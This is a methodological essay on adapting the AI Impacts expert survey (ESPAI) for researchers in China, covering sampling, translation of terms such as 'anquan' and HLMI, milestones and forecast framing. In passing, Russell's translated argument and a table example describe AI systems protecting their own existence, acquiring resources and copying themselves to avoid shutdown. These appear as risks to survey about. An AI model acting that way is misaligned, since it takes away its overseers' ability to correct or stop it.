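Society membership is a loose guide to who does AI research. The CCF covers all of computing, and the automation society covers fields such as industrial control. Their membership lists also omit researchers who never joined and most of those abroad. The societies also take public positions. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the CCF and the automation society both urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS. Members who disagree with their society's leaders might ignore a questionnaire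 sent in its name, or answer it more cautiously.

### Companies and state-backed laboratories

There is no public list of everyone who builds AI models at Chinese companies, but those who publish are on the conference lists. Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent together contributed 447 papers to ICLR 2026, more than the 332 from Tsinghua, the university with the most. A survey could draw a company stratum from these authors, but it would miss engineers who run large training projects and never write papers, as well as entire secretive teams.

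Lists of a model's contributors can fill part of this gap. *The Economist* traced the education of 483 people listed as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, though the list also included staff in marketing, design and management. When a Chinese developer publishes such a list, the organizers could use it to find people to survey, with a screening question to exclude those who don't do technical work.

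Otherwise they depend on managers or personal contacts to pass on the invitation. Colleagues on one team tend to think alike, so answers collected this way contain less information than their number suggests. If m people answer from each team and ρ is the correlation between the opinions of teammates, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a survey samples ten people from each of ten teams, and answers within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 answers give about as much information as 53 independent ones. This correction doesn't help if managers choose which teams take part. Results from such a sample should be reported separately from the main results, without a margin of error.

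State-backed laboratories are easier to cover because many publish papers and name their staff. According to Zhang's article, the Chinese Academy of Sciences has 3,453 AI researchers, more than any university, while Tencent has 992 and Alibaba has 633. A survey will still miss people who do classified or security-related work.

### Faults in the lists themselves

Different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet because they lose their characters and tones. For example, 张伟, 张薇 and 章威 all appear on English-language papers as "Wei Zhang". CSET's analysts found that working out authors' Chinese names and affiliations from English papers was the hardest step in building their collection.

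If the organizers merge two people called Wei Zhang into one record, one of them loses the chance to take part. If they list one Wei Zhang twice, he has twice the chance of selection and may be invited twice. To reduce these mistakes, they should compare email addresses, co-authors, research topics and the personal identifiers that many authors register, as well as names. Someone who reads Chinese should then check a random sample of the matches by hand.

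The same care is necessary when drawing the sample. If the organizers pick a fraction f of papers and invite every author, someone with k papers has a

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

chance of an invitation. With one paper in ten selected, that is 10% for a person with one paper and 41% for a person with five. Prolific senior researchers would dominate the sample. Drawing from a list of people, with each person on it once, avoids this.

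Some researchers have several affiliations. CSET recorded up to two per author on each paper, or three if one was foreign. The 2,943 affiliation claims covered 370 Chinese and 62 foreign institutions. Huang Tiejun, for example, held posts at both Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, so he could count as a university or a state laboratory researcher. The questionnaire should ask where respondents spend most of their working time, and in which country.

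Many students lose their university email address soon after graduating, and Digital Science estimates that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, compared with 30% in the West. If 15% of addresses are dead, 1,830 working invitations require about 2,150 names. The larger problem is bias, because the missing people are disproportionately young and newly employed by companies. Surveyors can reduce the loss by using papers from the past year and looking up a current address for everyone whose invitation bounces. Writing only to the corresponding author, whose address is printed on the paper, would tilt the sample toward senior people.

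Using country of first degree to infer where researchers work will misplace nearly a third of those with Chinese first degrees. About 97% of NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degree there, but only 69% of those with Chinese first degrees work in China. Asking separately about first degree, current workplace and, optionally, the country where the respondent grew up takes less than a minute.

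### How many people to invite

The sample has to be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the question is whether society should prioritize AI safety research more, and the organizers want to compare the shares who say yes in two groups of equal size. The number of answers required in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

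where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a one-in-twenty risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For 50% and 65%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2275 = 0.4775 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so telling them apart takes 167 answers per group. Telling 50% from 60% takes 385 per group. Reducing the difference by a third more than doubles the required sample because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

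The number of invitations needed depends on the response rate, which was 21% in the 2016 expert survey but 10% in the latest ESPAI round. It also depends on whether every respondent gets every question, since many ESPAI questions go to only a random part of the sample.

| Invitations per group | 50% against 65% | 50% against 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 21% reply, everyone gets the question | 800 | 1,830 |
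| 21% reply, half get the question | 1,590 | 3,670 |
| 10% reply, everyone gets the question | 1,670 | 3,850 |
| 10% reply, half get the question | 3,340 | 7,700 |

If the organizers send 1,830 invitations and give the question to only half the respondents, each group has about 192 answers. The chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60% falls from 80% to 51%, and the smallest difference they could detect with 80% power rises from 10 points to 14.

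The narrow milestones require even more respondents. The 2016 survey asked each respondent about four of the 32, so one in eight respondents saw any given milestone. Getting 385 answers on each would take 3,080 respondents per group and, at a 21% response rate, about 14,700 invitations. That is more than the total number of NeurIPS 2025 authors working in China. A survey of China should use perhaps eight milestones instead of 32 and ask everyone the most important questions, on the date of HLMI and the priority of safety research.

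The groups do not need to be the same size. If the comparison group already had 800 answers to the same question, around 255 from China would be enough to tell 50% from 60%. Joining a regular ESPAI round would therefore be much cheaper than surveying both groups from scratch.

### Strata

A stratum is a part of the population that organizers sample separately to make sure they have enough people from it. For researchers working in China, the most useful division is by employer, into universities, companies and state-backed laboratories. Without this division, readers could mistake a difference between academics and company researchers, like the one Field and colleagues found, for a difference between countries.

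Organizers should make the other division by career stage, separating students, researchers up to about ten years past the start of their PhD, and more senior people. Otherwise, the larger share of students in China would distort any comparison with the West. Organizers should use the same strata for the groups abroad.

It is tempting to take the same number of answers from each kind of employer, but that weakens the overall result. Suppose universities employ 75% of the population, companies 15% and state laboratories 10%. (These shares are only for illustration.) The organizers have to weight the answers back to the true shares, and the effective sample size is then

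1 / Σ(Wₕ² / nₕ)

where Wₕ is a stratum's share of the population and nₕ its number of answers, assuming that opinions vary about as much in each. With 400 answers split equally, the national figure is only as precise as one from 224 randomly chosen people. Taking 240 from universities and 80 from each of the others raises this to 364, and still gives a margin of error of about 11 points for company researchers. This is a better compromise, unless the survey is mainly about companies.

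Adding more strata quickly leaves too few people in each. Three kinds of employer and three career stages make nine strata per country. With 385 answers, each stratum would average about 43 people and have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The organizers should therefore set separate targets for employer and career stage, and avoid reporting results for combinations such as "senior researchers at state laboratories".

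A reasonable target is 385 responses from each of three groups: researchers working in China, Chinese-educated researchers abroad, and researchers abroad who were educated elsewhere. That would take about 5,500 invitations in total at a 21% response rate, or 11,550 at 10%. At the lower rate, the organizers would have to invite nearly every Chinese-educated NeurIPS author abroad, so they should include ICML and ICLR authors from the start. They could first invite 500 randomly chosen people from each group, then use the response rates to decide how many more to invite.

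## Translating and updating the questions

The organizers should translate from the survey file that respondents saw in 2016, because published accounts of its wording differ. One answer option for the question about Russell's problem is "a very important problem" on AI Impacts' page about the survey but "an important problem" in the article by Grace and colleagues. The fixed time horizons are 10, 20 and 50 years on the page and 10, 25 and 50 in the article. AI Impacts also says that, because of a typo, one HLMI question asked about 40 years instead of 50. A translator who had only the article could produce questions that differ from the ones respondents answered in 2016.

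### What *anquan* covers

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which causes trouble for engineers, as Xingyu Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University describes in *Not All anquan Is the Same*. In engineering, safety is mostly about a system harming its surroundings, and security is about threats in the surroundings harming the system. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a change of mission, but the two names would be identical in Chinese if a translator used *anquan* for both words.

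Official documents use the word even more broadly. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists 31 *anquan* risks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The committee tells companies to filter out illegal content, protect personal data, and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Its own English title uses "security", but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they thought the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

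Observers disagree about which meaning comes first. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks in a later set of standards, and concludes that political security has priority. It disputes the view of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. Both could be right about the documents, but neither addresses how survey respondents understand 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) in a questionnaire.

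This ambiguity could create a national difference out of nothing. Suppose that 60% of researchers everywhere want more research on cyberattacks, and 40% want more on loss of control. If a share q of respondents think the question is about cyberattacks, and the rest think it is about loss of control, the share who answer "more" is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

If q is 0.7 in Beijing and 0.2 in California, 54% of Beijing respondents and 44% of California respondents would ask for more safety research, even though the two groups hold the same opinions.

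### Repairing the safety question

The ESPAI's definition of AI safety research removes part of the ambiguity. Its examples mention "long-term existential risks", so respondents are unlikely to think only of content filters. But the definition covers any research aimed mainly at minimizing "potential risks", which doesn't exclude cybersecurity or content control. Its examples also include policy research on maximizing AI's public benefits, which could cover a plan for spreading AI through Chinese industry.

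A list of things that don't count would help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes one, under which work on non-existential catastrophes doesn't automatically qualify. However, it does count protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks, so even specialists in existential risk don't neatly separate safety from security.

Zhao wants Chinese engineers to translate "security" as *anbao* (安保) and keep *anquan* for "safety". He admits that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, and respondents might think of security guards. His other advice, which is easier to adopt, is to put the English word in brackets at first mention, as in 人工智能安全（AI safety）.

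The organizers should ask the general question first, with the ESPAI's definition and examples unchanged, so that they can compare the answers with earlier rounds. They could then ask how much society should prioritize each kind of research separately:

| Research aimed at preventing or reducing | Draft Chinese | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 系统故障和事故 | A self-driving car fails to see a cyclist |
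| Loss of control | 人类无法纠正或关闭人工智能系统 | A system copies itself to avoid shutdown |
| Attacks on AI | 针对人工智能系统的攻击 | Someone tampers with training data |
| Misuse | 有人利用人工智能造成严重危害 | A terrorist gets help making a virus |
| Prohibited content | 生成违法或不良内容 | A chatbot writes something the law forbids |
| Social harm | 失业等社会影响 | Many people lose their jobs at once |

These categories are compatible with how at least one prominent Chinese expert divides the subject. In an interview published by Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, Xue Lan names misuse, loss of control and systemic risks, and calls loss of control the most concerning.

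### Terms for advanced AI and its dangers

An agreed bilingual glossary would save the translators a lot of work, but Brookings and Tsinghua University produced two separate glossaries, though their work is often described as joint. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions so that each side could see what the other meant. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine.

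The survey shouldn't borrow terms from the glossaries without checking their definitions. The American definition of existential risk, for example, covers events that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make half of global infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. A year-long power failure could qualify without threatening humanity's survival.

The table compares possible Chinese terms. Nobody seems to have measured their connotations among AI researchers, so the third column contains suggestions for interviewers to test.

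| English term | Chinese candidates | Likely connotations |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 通用人工智能 | The standard term; 通用 also means "general-purpose", as in today's general-purpose language models |
| Strong AI | 强人工智能 | A machine with a mind or consciousness |
| HLMI | 高水平机器智能; 高级机器智能 | The first sounds official, as in "high-standard opening up"; the second could describe a premium product |
| Alignment | 对齐; 价值对齐 | Training methods for chatbots; in office slang, 对齐 also means getting colleagues to agree |
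| Loss of control | 失控 | Anything from a malfunction to a takeover |
| Existential risk | 生存风险; 存在风险 | The first can also describe a company's struggle to survive; the second can read as "there is a risk" |

The best translation of HLMI is probably 高水平机器智能, followed by the English abbreviation. Few respondents will have seen the phrase before, so they will have a reason to read the definition. "Strong AI" is more familiar, but it made some of Zeng and Sun's respondents think of consciousness.

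失控 needs a definition too. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It proposes that a system is out of control if it doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition is broad enough to include a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund. The entry also applies 失控 to knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons falling into the wrong hands, which English speakers would call misuse.

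The term "existential risk" may also sound foreign. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?"), Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting (2025) treats it as American terminology and argues that it presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Respondents might share the worry but reject the term, so the questionnaire can describe the outcome instead, for example "all humans die" (全人类灭绝).

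### First example: the definition of HLMI

Here is a draft of the definition:

> 如果对于每一项任务，都有机器能在没有人协助的情况下比人类劳动者做得更好，而且成本更低，我们就说“高水平机器智能”（HLMI）已经实现。有些任务在某些方面只因为由人来做才有优势，例如担任人民陪审员，请不要考虑这些方面。请判断技术上能否做到，不要考虑人们是否会采用。

A literal back-translation reads:

> If for each task there are machines that can, with no person assisting, do it better than human laborers and at lower cost, we say that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has been realized. Some tasks have an advantage in certain respects only because a person does them, such as serving as a people's assessor; please do not consider these respects. Please judge whether it is technically possible, and do not consider whether people will adopt it.

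Several things have shifted:

- **One machine or many.** Chinese nouns don't usually show number, so a closer translation of "unaided machines" could suggest a single machine that does everything. The draft allows a different machine for each task, which is clearer than the English. If English readers mostly imagine one machine, the clearer version could produce earlier dates.
- **Workers.** The obvious word, 工人, suggests factory workers. 劳动者 covers everyone who works, but it sounds like a labor law.
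- **The jury.** In China, people's assessors (人民陪审员) are citizens who hear cases alongside judges. They are the nearest local equivalent to jurors, but the example may make people think about legal eligibility instead of whether the public would accept a machine.
- **Feasibility.** The usual noun, 可行性, appears in "feasibility study", which covers finance and regulation as well as engineering. "Technically possible" avoids this, though a hasty reader might forget that the machine must also be cheaper.

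The translators must also use different words for "task" (任务) and "occupation" (职业). The everyday word 工作 can mean either, and using it for both would make the questions on HLMI and full automation nearly identical. The English also mixes the two terms in its definition of full automation, which refers to machines that could carry out "the task" for any occupation.

### Second example: Russell's argument

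Russell's passage is harder because it combines decision theory, optimization and old stories. A draft might read:

> 对于高度先进的人工智能，主要的担忧不是它会神秘地产生意识，而只是它做出高质量决策的能力。这里的“质量”，是指所采取行动的结果的期望效用。于是就有了问题：
>
> 1. 效用函数未必与人类的价值观完全一致，而人类的价值观至少可以说很难准确界定。
>
> 2. 任何能力足够强的智能系统，都会倾向于确保自己继续存在，并获取物质资源和计算资源。这不是为了资源本身，而是为了完成交给它的任务。
>
> 如果一个系统要优化一个含有n个变量的函数，而目标只取决于其中k个变量（k<n），它往往会把其余不受约束的变量设为极端值。如果其中某个变量恰好是我们在意的，系统找到的解就可能非常糟糕。这其实就是神灯精灵、魔法师的学徒或迈达斯国王的老故事（迈达斯碰到的东西全都变成金子，连食物也不例外）：你得到的恰恰是你要求的，而不是你想要的。

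And back into English:

> The main worry about highly advanced AI is its ability to make high-quality decisions, not that it will mysteriously become conscious. "Quality" here means the expected utility of the results of its actions. This ability is a problem for two reasons. First, the utility function may not fully agree with humanity's values, which are very hard to define exactly. Second, any sufficiently capable intelligent system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire material and computing resources, because these help it complete its task. If a system has to optimize a function with n variables, and the goal depends on only k of them (k<n), it will often give the other, unconstrained variables extreme values. If we care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible. You get exactly what you asked for instead of what you wanted, as in the old stories of the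 genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice, and King Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold, even food.

Readers in China may be more likely than those in the West to object to the opening sentence, in which Russell says that consciousness isn't the main concern. Tsinghua CISS quotes an official framework in which the loss of human control involves AI developing self-awareness, so some readers may think Russell has missed the point. The translators should still keep the sentence, because without it people who believe machines can't be conscious may dismiss the whole argument.

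The translation uses 一致 ("in agreement") for "aligned" because 对齐 would make many researchers think of current chatbot training methods. It also changes the system's "preference" for survival to a "tendency", which sounds less like a desire. This wording probably suits the argument, but it could make the danger seem milder.

The stories need the most care to translate. Chinese readers know the lamp from Aladdin, where the spirit is mostly a helpful servant. The draft keeps Midas and explains what went wrong, rather than replacing him with the idiom 点石成金, "turning stone into gold", which is usually praise for someone who makes ordinary material excellent.

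One possible Chinese substitute is the story in the *Mencius* of a farmer who pulls on his seedlings to make them taller and kills them (拔苗助长). The story shows how pursuing one variable can ruin the others. But the farmer does the damage himself, and people usually tell it as a warning against haste, so it could nudge respondents toward wanting slower AI development.

### Milestones tied to American life

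Respondents need to be familiar with American institutions to understand some of the 32 milestones. The second column below shows how many years from 2016 Grace and colleagues' respondents expected it to take for AI to have a 50% chance of success.

| 2016 milestone | Years | Possible equivalent | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | A song good enough for the week's 40 most-played new songs on QQ Music | Fan campaigns may affect the two charts differently |
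| A song listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift | 10.8 | The same for Jay Chou | One singer's style may be easier to imitate |
| A *New York Times* best-seller | 33 | A novel good enough for a national list of best-selling new fiction | A general list would be harder, because old titles hold many places |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | The S.-T. Yau College Student Mathematics Contest | The Yau contest requires more advanced knowledge |
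| Winning the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | A national mahjong tournament | Luck and hidden information play different roles |

To match the difficulty of the charts, the organizers can divide the number of new songs that enter each chart in a year by the number released. If one new song in 5,000 reaches the US chart and one in 20,000 reaches the Chinese one, they should use a longer Chinese chart. They could then ask researchers who know both countries to rank all the tasks by difficulty, without telling them which ones are replacements.

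Some smaller details also need adapting for Chinese respondents. Two milestones concern "easily Googleable" questions, but Google's search engine is blocked in mainland China, so the translation should refer to search engines in general. One sample question is about home insurance and roof replacement, which means little to someone living in a Beijing apartment block. The translation milestone lists Chinese among languages "known to be difficult", which would seem odd to a Chinese reader.

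### Milestones that AI has already reached

Many of these items don't need a Chinese equivalent because they are no longer about the future. In 2016, respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, and those ten years are now over. They expected the Putnam competition milestone around 2050, but in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, above the best human score of 90.

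The 2016 questionnaire counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year. A missing demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a milestone is still ahead. A provisional sorting of some of the items might look like this:

| Status in October 2026 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Reached | Translation at the level of a fluent amateur; transcribing speech; answering simple factual questions; high-school essays; simple Python programs; all Atari games; the Putnam competition |
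| Largely reached, though not exactly as worded | StarCraft II (DeepMind's AlphaStar beat nearly all human players in 2019, but didn't work from video of the screen); poker (the program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, but not at the World Series) |
| Needs checking just before launch | Publishable theorems; folding laundry at a shop employee's speed; a 5-kilometer race against the fastest runners |
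| Probably still ahead | Assembling any LEGO set; beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played |

A few specialists should check the sorting against the full descriptions. For example, the theorem milestone requires a system to routinely choose theorems as well as prove them.

The milestones AI has already reached are still useful for judging the old forecasts. The 32 items drew 1,200 forecasts in 2016. If 17% came from people educated in China, there are about 200 from this group to score, enough for a rough comparison of whether their shorter timelines were more accurate. A new survey could also pick one or two of these tasks and ask whether AI can already do them, which would show if some groups expect faster progress because they know more about recent results.

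With room for about eight milestones, four could be old and four new. The old ones should be culturally neutral, still unachieved, and keep their 2016 wording. The new ones should be hard enough to last several years, such as wiring an apartment, or taking a machine learning project from first idea to accepted paper without human help. Building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model, which were added in the 2023 ESPAI, may both already be too easy. If the organizers change an old item, they should show half the respondents the old version and half the new one to measure the effect of the change.

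### From first draft to pilot

Survey researchers usually recommend a team approach to translation, known as TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). For this survey it could work as follows:

1. Two people translate the questionnaire independently. One should be a professional translator and the other an AI researcher who works in Chinese.
2. The translators compare their versions with AI researchers from a university, a company and a laboratory abroad. Places where the two versions differ often reveal ambiguity in the English.
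3. One person with a good knowledge of both survey design and AI settles the remaining disagreements and records the reasons.
4. Interviewers ask researchers to read the questions aloud and say what they are thinking as they answer.
5. The team revises the wording, repeats some interviews, and runs a pilot with perhaps 50 people outside the main sample.

Many surveys instead rely on back-translation, in which a second translator puts the Chinese into English and the organizers compare it with the original. This catches omissions and plain mistakes, but it can miss the errors that matter most here. A back-translator who knows the field will turn 人工智能安全 into "AI safety", which matches the original even if half the respondents think of cybersecurity. They will also translate a misleading 存在风险 as the intended "existential risk", so the comparison won't reveal the error.

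Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong. "People's assessor" doesn't match the original "jury member", though it may work better for Chinese readers. A literal translation would match more closely but be harder to understand.

In the interviews, people should answer before the interviewer probes. Useful follow-up questions include "Which kinds of research did you have in mind?", "Did you imagine one machine or many?" and "What would 失控 look like?" If a share p of the population misreads a question, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees does so is

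1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in ten misreads a question, 20 interviews have an 88% chance of including at least one person who does. The interviewer still has to notice the misreading, and volunteers may read more carefully than busy respondents. The team should also interview some English speakers, because they may misread the original in the same way. If they do, correcting the misunderstanding only in Chinese would make the two versions less comparable.

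The pilot then shows how long the questionnaire takes, where people stop, and which questions they skip. It can't show why someone chose an answer, so it doesn't replace the interviews.

### Chinese or English?

Researchers who publish at NeurIPS can read English, so the organizers could send them the original questionnaire. That would avoid translation errors and keep the wording identical to earlier ESPAI rounds. Many Chinese researchers also first learned terms such as "alignment" in English and use the English words when speaking Chinese.

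But reading a technical paper in one's own field is different from working through Russell's passage in a 12-minute survey. An English-only questionnaire would also put off people who publish mainly in Chinese, and perhaps make respondents feel they are addressing a foreign audience. Chinese is therefore the better default for researchers in China, with the English for key terms in brackets.

Researchers can measure the effect of this choice. The invitation should be in both languages so its language doesn't influence who responds. It would ask people whether they could comfortably complete a survey in either language. The software would randomly assign a version to those who say yes and give everyone else the version in their stronger language. For each question, the estimated language effect is the bilingual respondents' average answer in the Chinese version minus their average in the English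 version.

If all 385 respondents working in China were bilingual, the test could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. Including the 385 Chinese-educated researchers abroad would double the sample and lower the detectable difference to about 10 points, provided that language affects both groups similarly. The organizers should also compare how many people abandon each version, because if those with weaker English give up halfway through the English one, the people who finish the two versions are no longer comparable.

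A difference could come from a bad translation or from the associations that each language brings. Asking "Which of these did you count as AI safety research?" at the end, with the six kinds in the earlier table as options, would help to tell these apart. If readers of the Chinese version tick cyberattacks and prohibited content far more often, the word *anquan* is a likely cause. If both groups tick the same boxes but still disagree about priorities, the cause is probably something else, perhaps whom they imagine reading their answers.

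## Asking for forecasts and ratings that compare across countries

Even a perfectly translated survey in China could show a difference between countries that isn't real if it asks for forecasts in a different form than earlier surveys did, or if people in different countries use rating scales differently.

### Two ways to ask for a date

In the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI).

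The fixed-years framing produces later forecasts than the fixed-probabilities framing. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. Among those asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. In 2023, the average forecast curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and after 34 years in the fixed-years framing.

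The medians on AI Impacts' page about the 2016 round suggest that the effect grows with distance:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

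For truck drivers, respondents gave a 50% chance within 10 years under both framings. For the job of AI researcher, half the sample gave a 50% chance within 50 years, while the other half gave only a 10% chance by then.

Nobody knows which framing is more accurate. Grace and colleagues saw the effect in all their forecasting questions and in their pilots, and earlier research on forecasting had found it too. One possible reason is that asking when an event will be 90% likely assumes that it eventually will be. Someone who doubts this has to write "never", whereas in the fixed-years framing they can enter 0%.

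A Chinese survey that uses only one framing therefore can't be compared with a Western average of both. The combined 2023 forecast was 24 years. Researchers in China with the same opinions would appear to expect HLMI seven years sooner if they saw only the fixed-probabilities framing, and ten years later if they saw only the fixed-years framing. Either error is close in size to the 11-year regional gap found that year.

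The organizers should randomly assign half the respondents in each country to each framing and keep each person in the same one throughout, as the ESPAI does. They should then compare countries within each framing before combining the two. With 385 respondents per country and forecasts as spread out as in 2016, they could detect horizons about 1.3 times as long in one country as in the other. They would probably miss a difference between countries in the framing effect unless it was about 1.6 times as strong in one as in the other.

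### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes forecasts even more. The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor was 77 years in 2016 and still 56 years in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations besides the effect of considering particular jobs first. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Some people may think of occupations as involving physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. Others may overlook the instruction to ignore adoption. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi raises a version of this last possibility, that people expect society to keep at least one job for humans.

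An experiment could separate some of these causes. The organizers could put the sentence about disruption before both questions. They could also split the respondents who forecast full automation, asking half about particular jobs before the forecast and half after it. If the gap is smaller among those asked about jobs afterward, thinking through examples is part of the cause.

The sentence about disruption may also cause a problem in China. A researcher there could reasonably wonder whether tighter export controls on chips count as a "major negative disruption". Interviewers who test the questionnaire should ask people what disruptions they imagined.

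The ESPAI also estimates the time to human-level performance indirectly. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If it has covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15 at the same speed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a median of 19 years with this method, close to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 years for full automation. The method doesn't depend on the definition of HLMI or full automation. But it assumes that progress continues at the same rate, and it would produce national differences if researchers in different countries worked in different areas.

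### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two framings, analysts have to turn each person's three answers into a full curve of probability against time. Suppose respondent A gives the median answers from 2016: a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. These answers are three points on the curve.

The ESPAI team uses a gamma distribution, whose cumulative form is

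F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it along the time axis. The constant Γ(k) makes the total probability 1. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize

S = [F(15) − 0.1]² + [F(40) − 0.5]² + [F(100) − 0.9]²

This is the least-squares method, which finds the curve with the smallest total of squared misses. For respondent A, the best values are about k = 2.1 and θ = 23.2 years. The fitted curve gives 12%, 48% and 92% at the three dates, so it misses each answer by about two percentage points. It crosses 50% after about 41 years.

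The procedure is the same for a respondent in the fixed-years framing, except that the questionnaire lists the years and the respondent gives a probability for each.

Now add an optimist, B, and a skeptic, C. The standard method takes the mean of everyone's probability at each date:

| Years from now | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12% | 60% | 1% | 24% | 12% |
| 40 | 48% | 91% | 3% | 47% | 48% |
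| 100 | 92% | 100% | 10% | 67% | 92% |

The mean curve crosses 50% after about 44 years. But if C's probability keeps rising along its gamma curve, the mean doesn't reach 80% for more than 300 years, because one person in three remains unconvinced.

Averaging the years themselves would be worse. In 2023, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, but the median was 50. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so four such answers would be enough to produce that mean.

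Some of the survey answers were also careless. Some people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and 196 gave probabilities that fell over time, even though an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. A new questionnaire could flag such mistakes immediately. It could also show each person the curve fitted to their answers and let them correct it, as long as the software keeps the original answers for comparison with earlier rounds.

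### How much the analysis matters

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 forecasts for AI Impacts using different methods. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Still, replacing the gamma with curves that pass through every point hardly changed the overall forecast, apparently because most of the fits were acceptable.

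Using the median instead of the mean made much more difference. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, as in the example with A, B and C. For full automation of labor, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so neither the mean nor the median describes the group very well.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and full automation answers, with equal weight for each:

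| 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published date for a 50% chance of full automation is 2116. The argument for combining the HLMI and full automation forecasts is that people otherwise quote the one they prefer. Of seven papers that cited either forecast, six reported only HLMI. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of opinion as well. For 2048, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

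It would be better to keep the two questions separate when comparing countries, because the difference between their answers may vary by country. The organizers should publish the mean and median curves. If two countries' means differ a lot but their medians differ little, a group of skeptics or enthusiasts in one country is a more likely explanation than a general difference in opinion. The organizers should also run the same code on every country's answers and release the raw numbers.

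### Small changes to borrowed questions

Question format also affects answers about the risk of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the ESPAI question on extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

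Much of this difference probably comes from who attends such an event. But the organizers also added a parenthetical remark containing the word "unimpeded" and had respondents choose a range instead of entering a number. More than two years had also passed. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. A Chinese survey that borrowed the question with similar edits would have the same problem.

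Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect from a study by Karger's team, which asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. Estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the form of the question, and were much lower when the graduates saw the odds of some rare events first. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but it is safest to use the same examples, or none, in every country.

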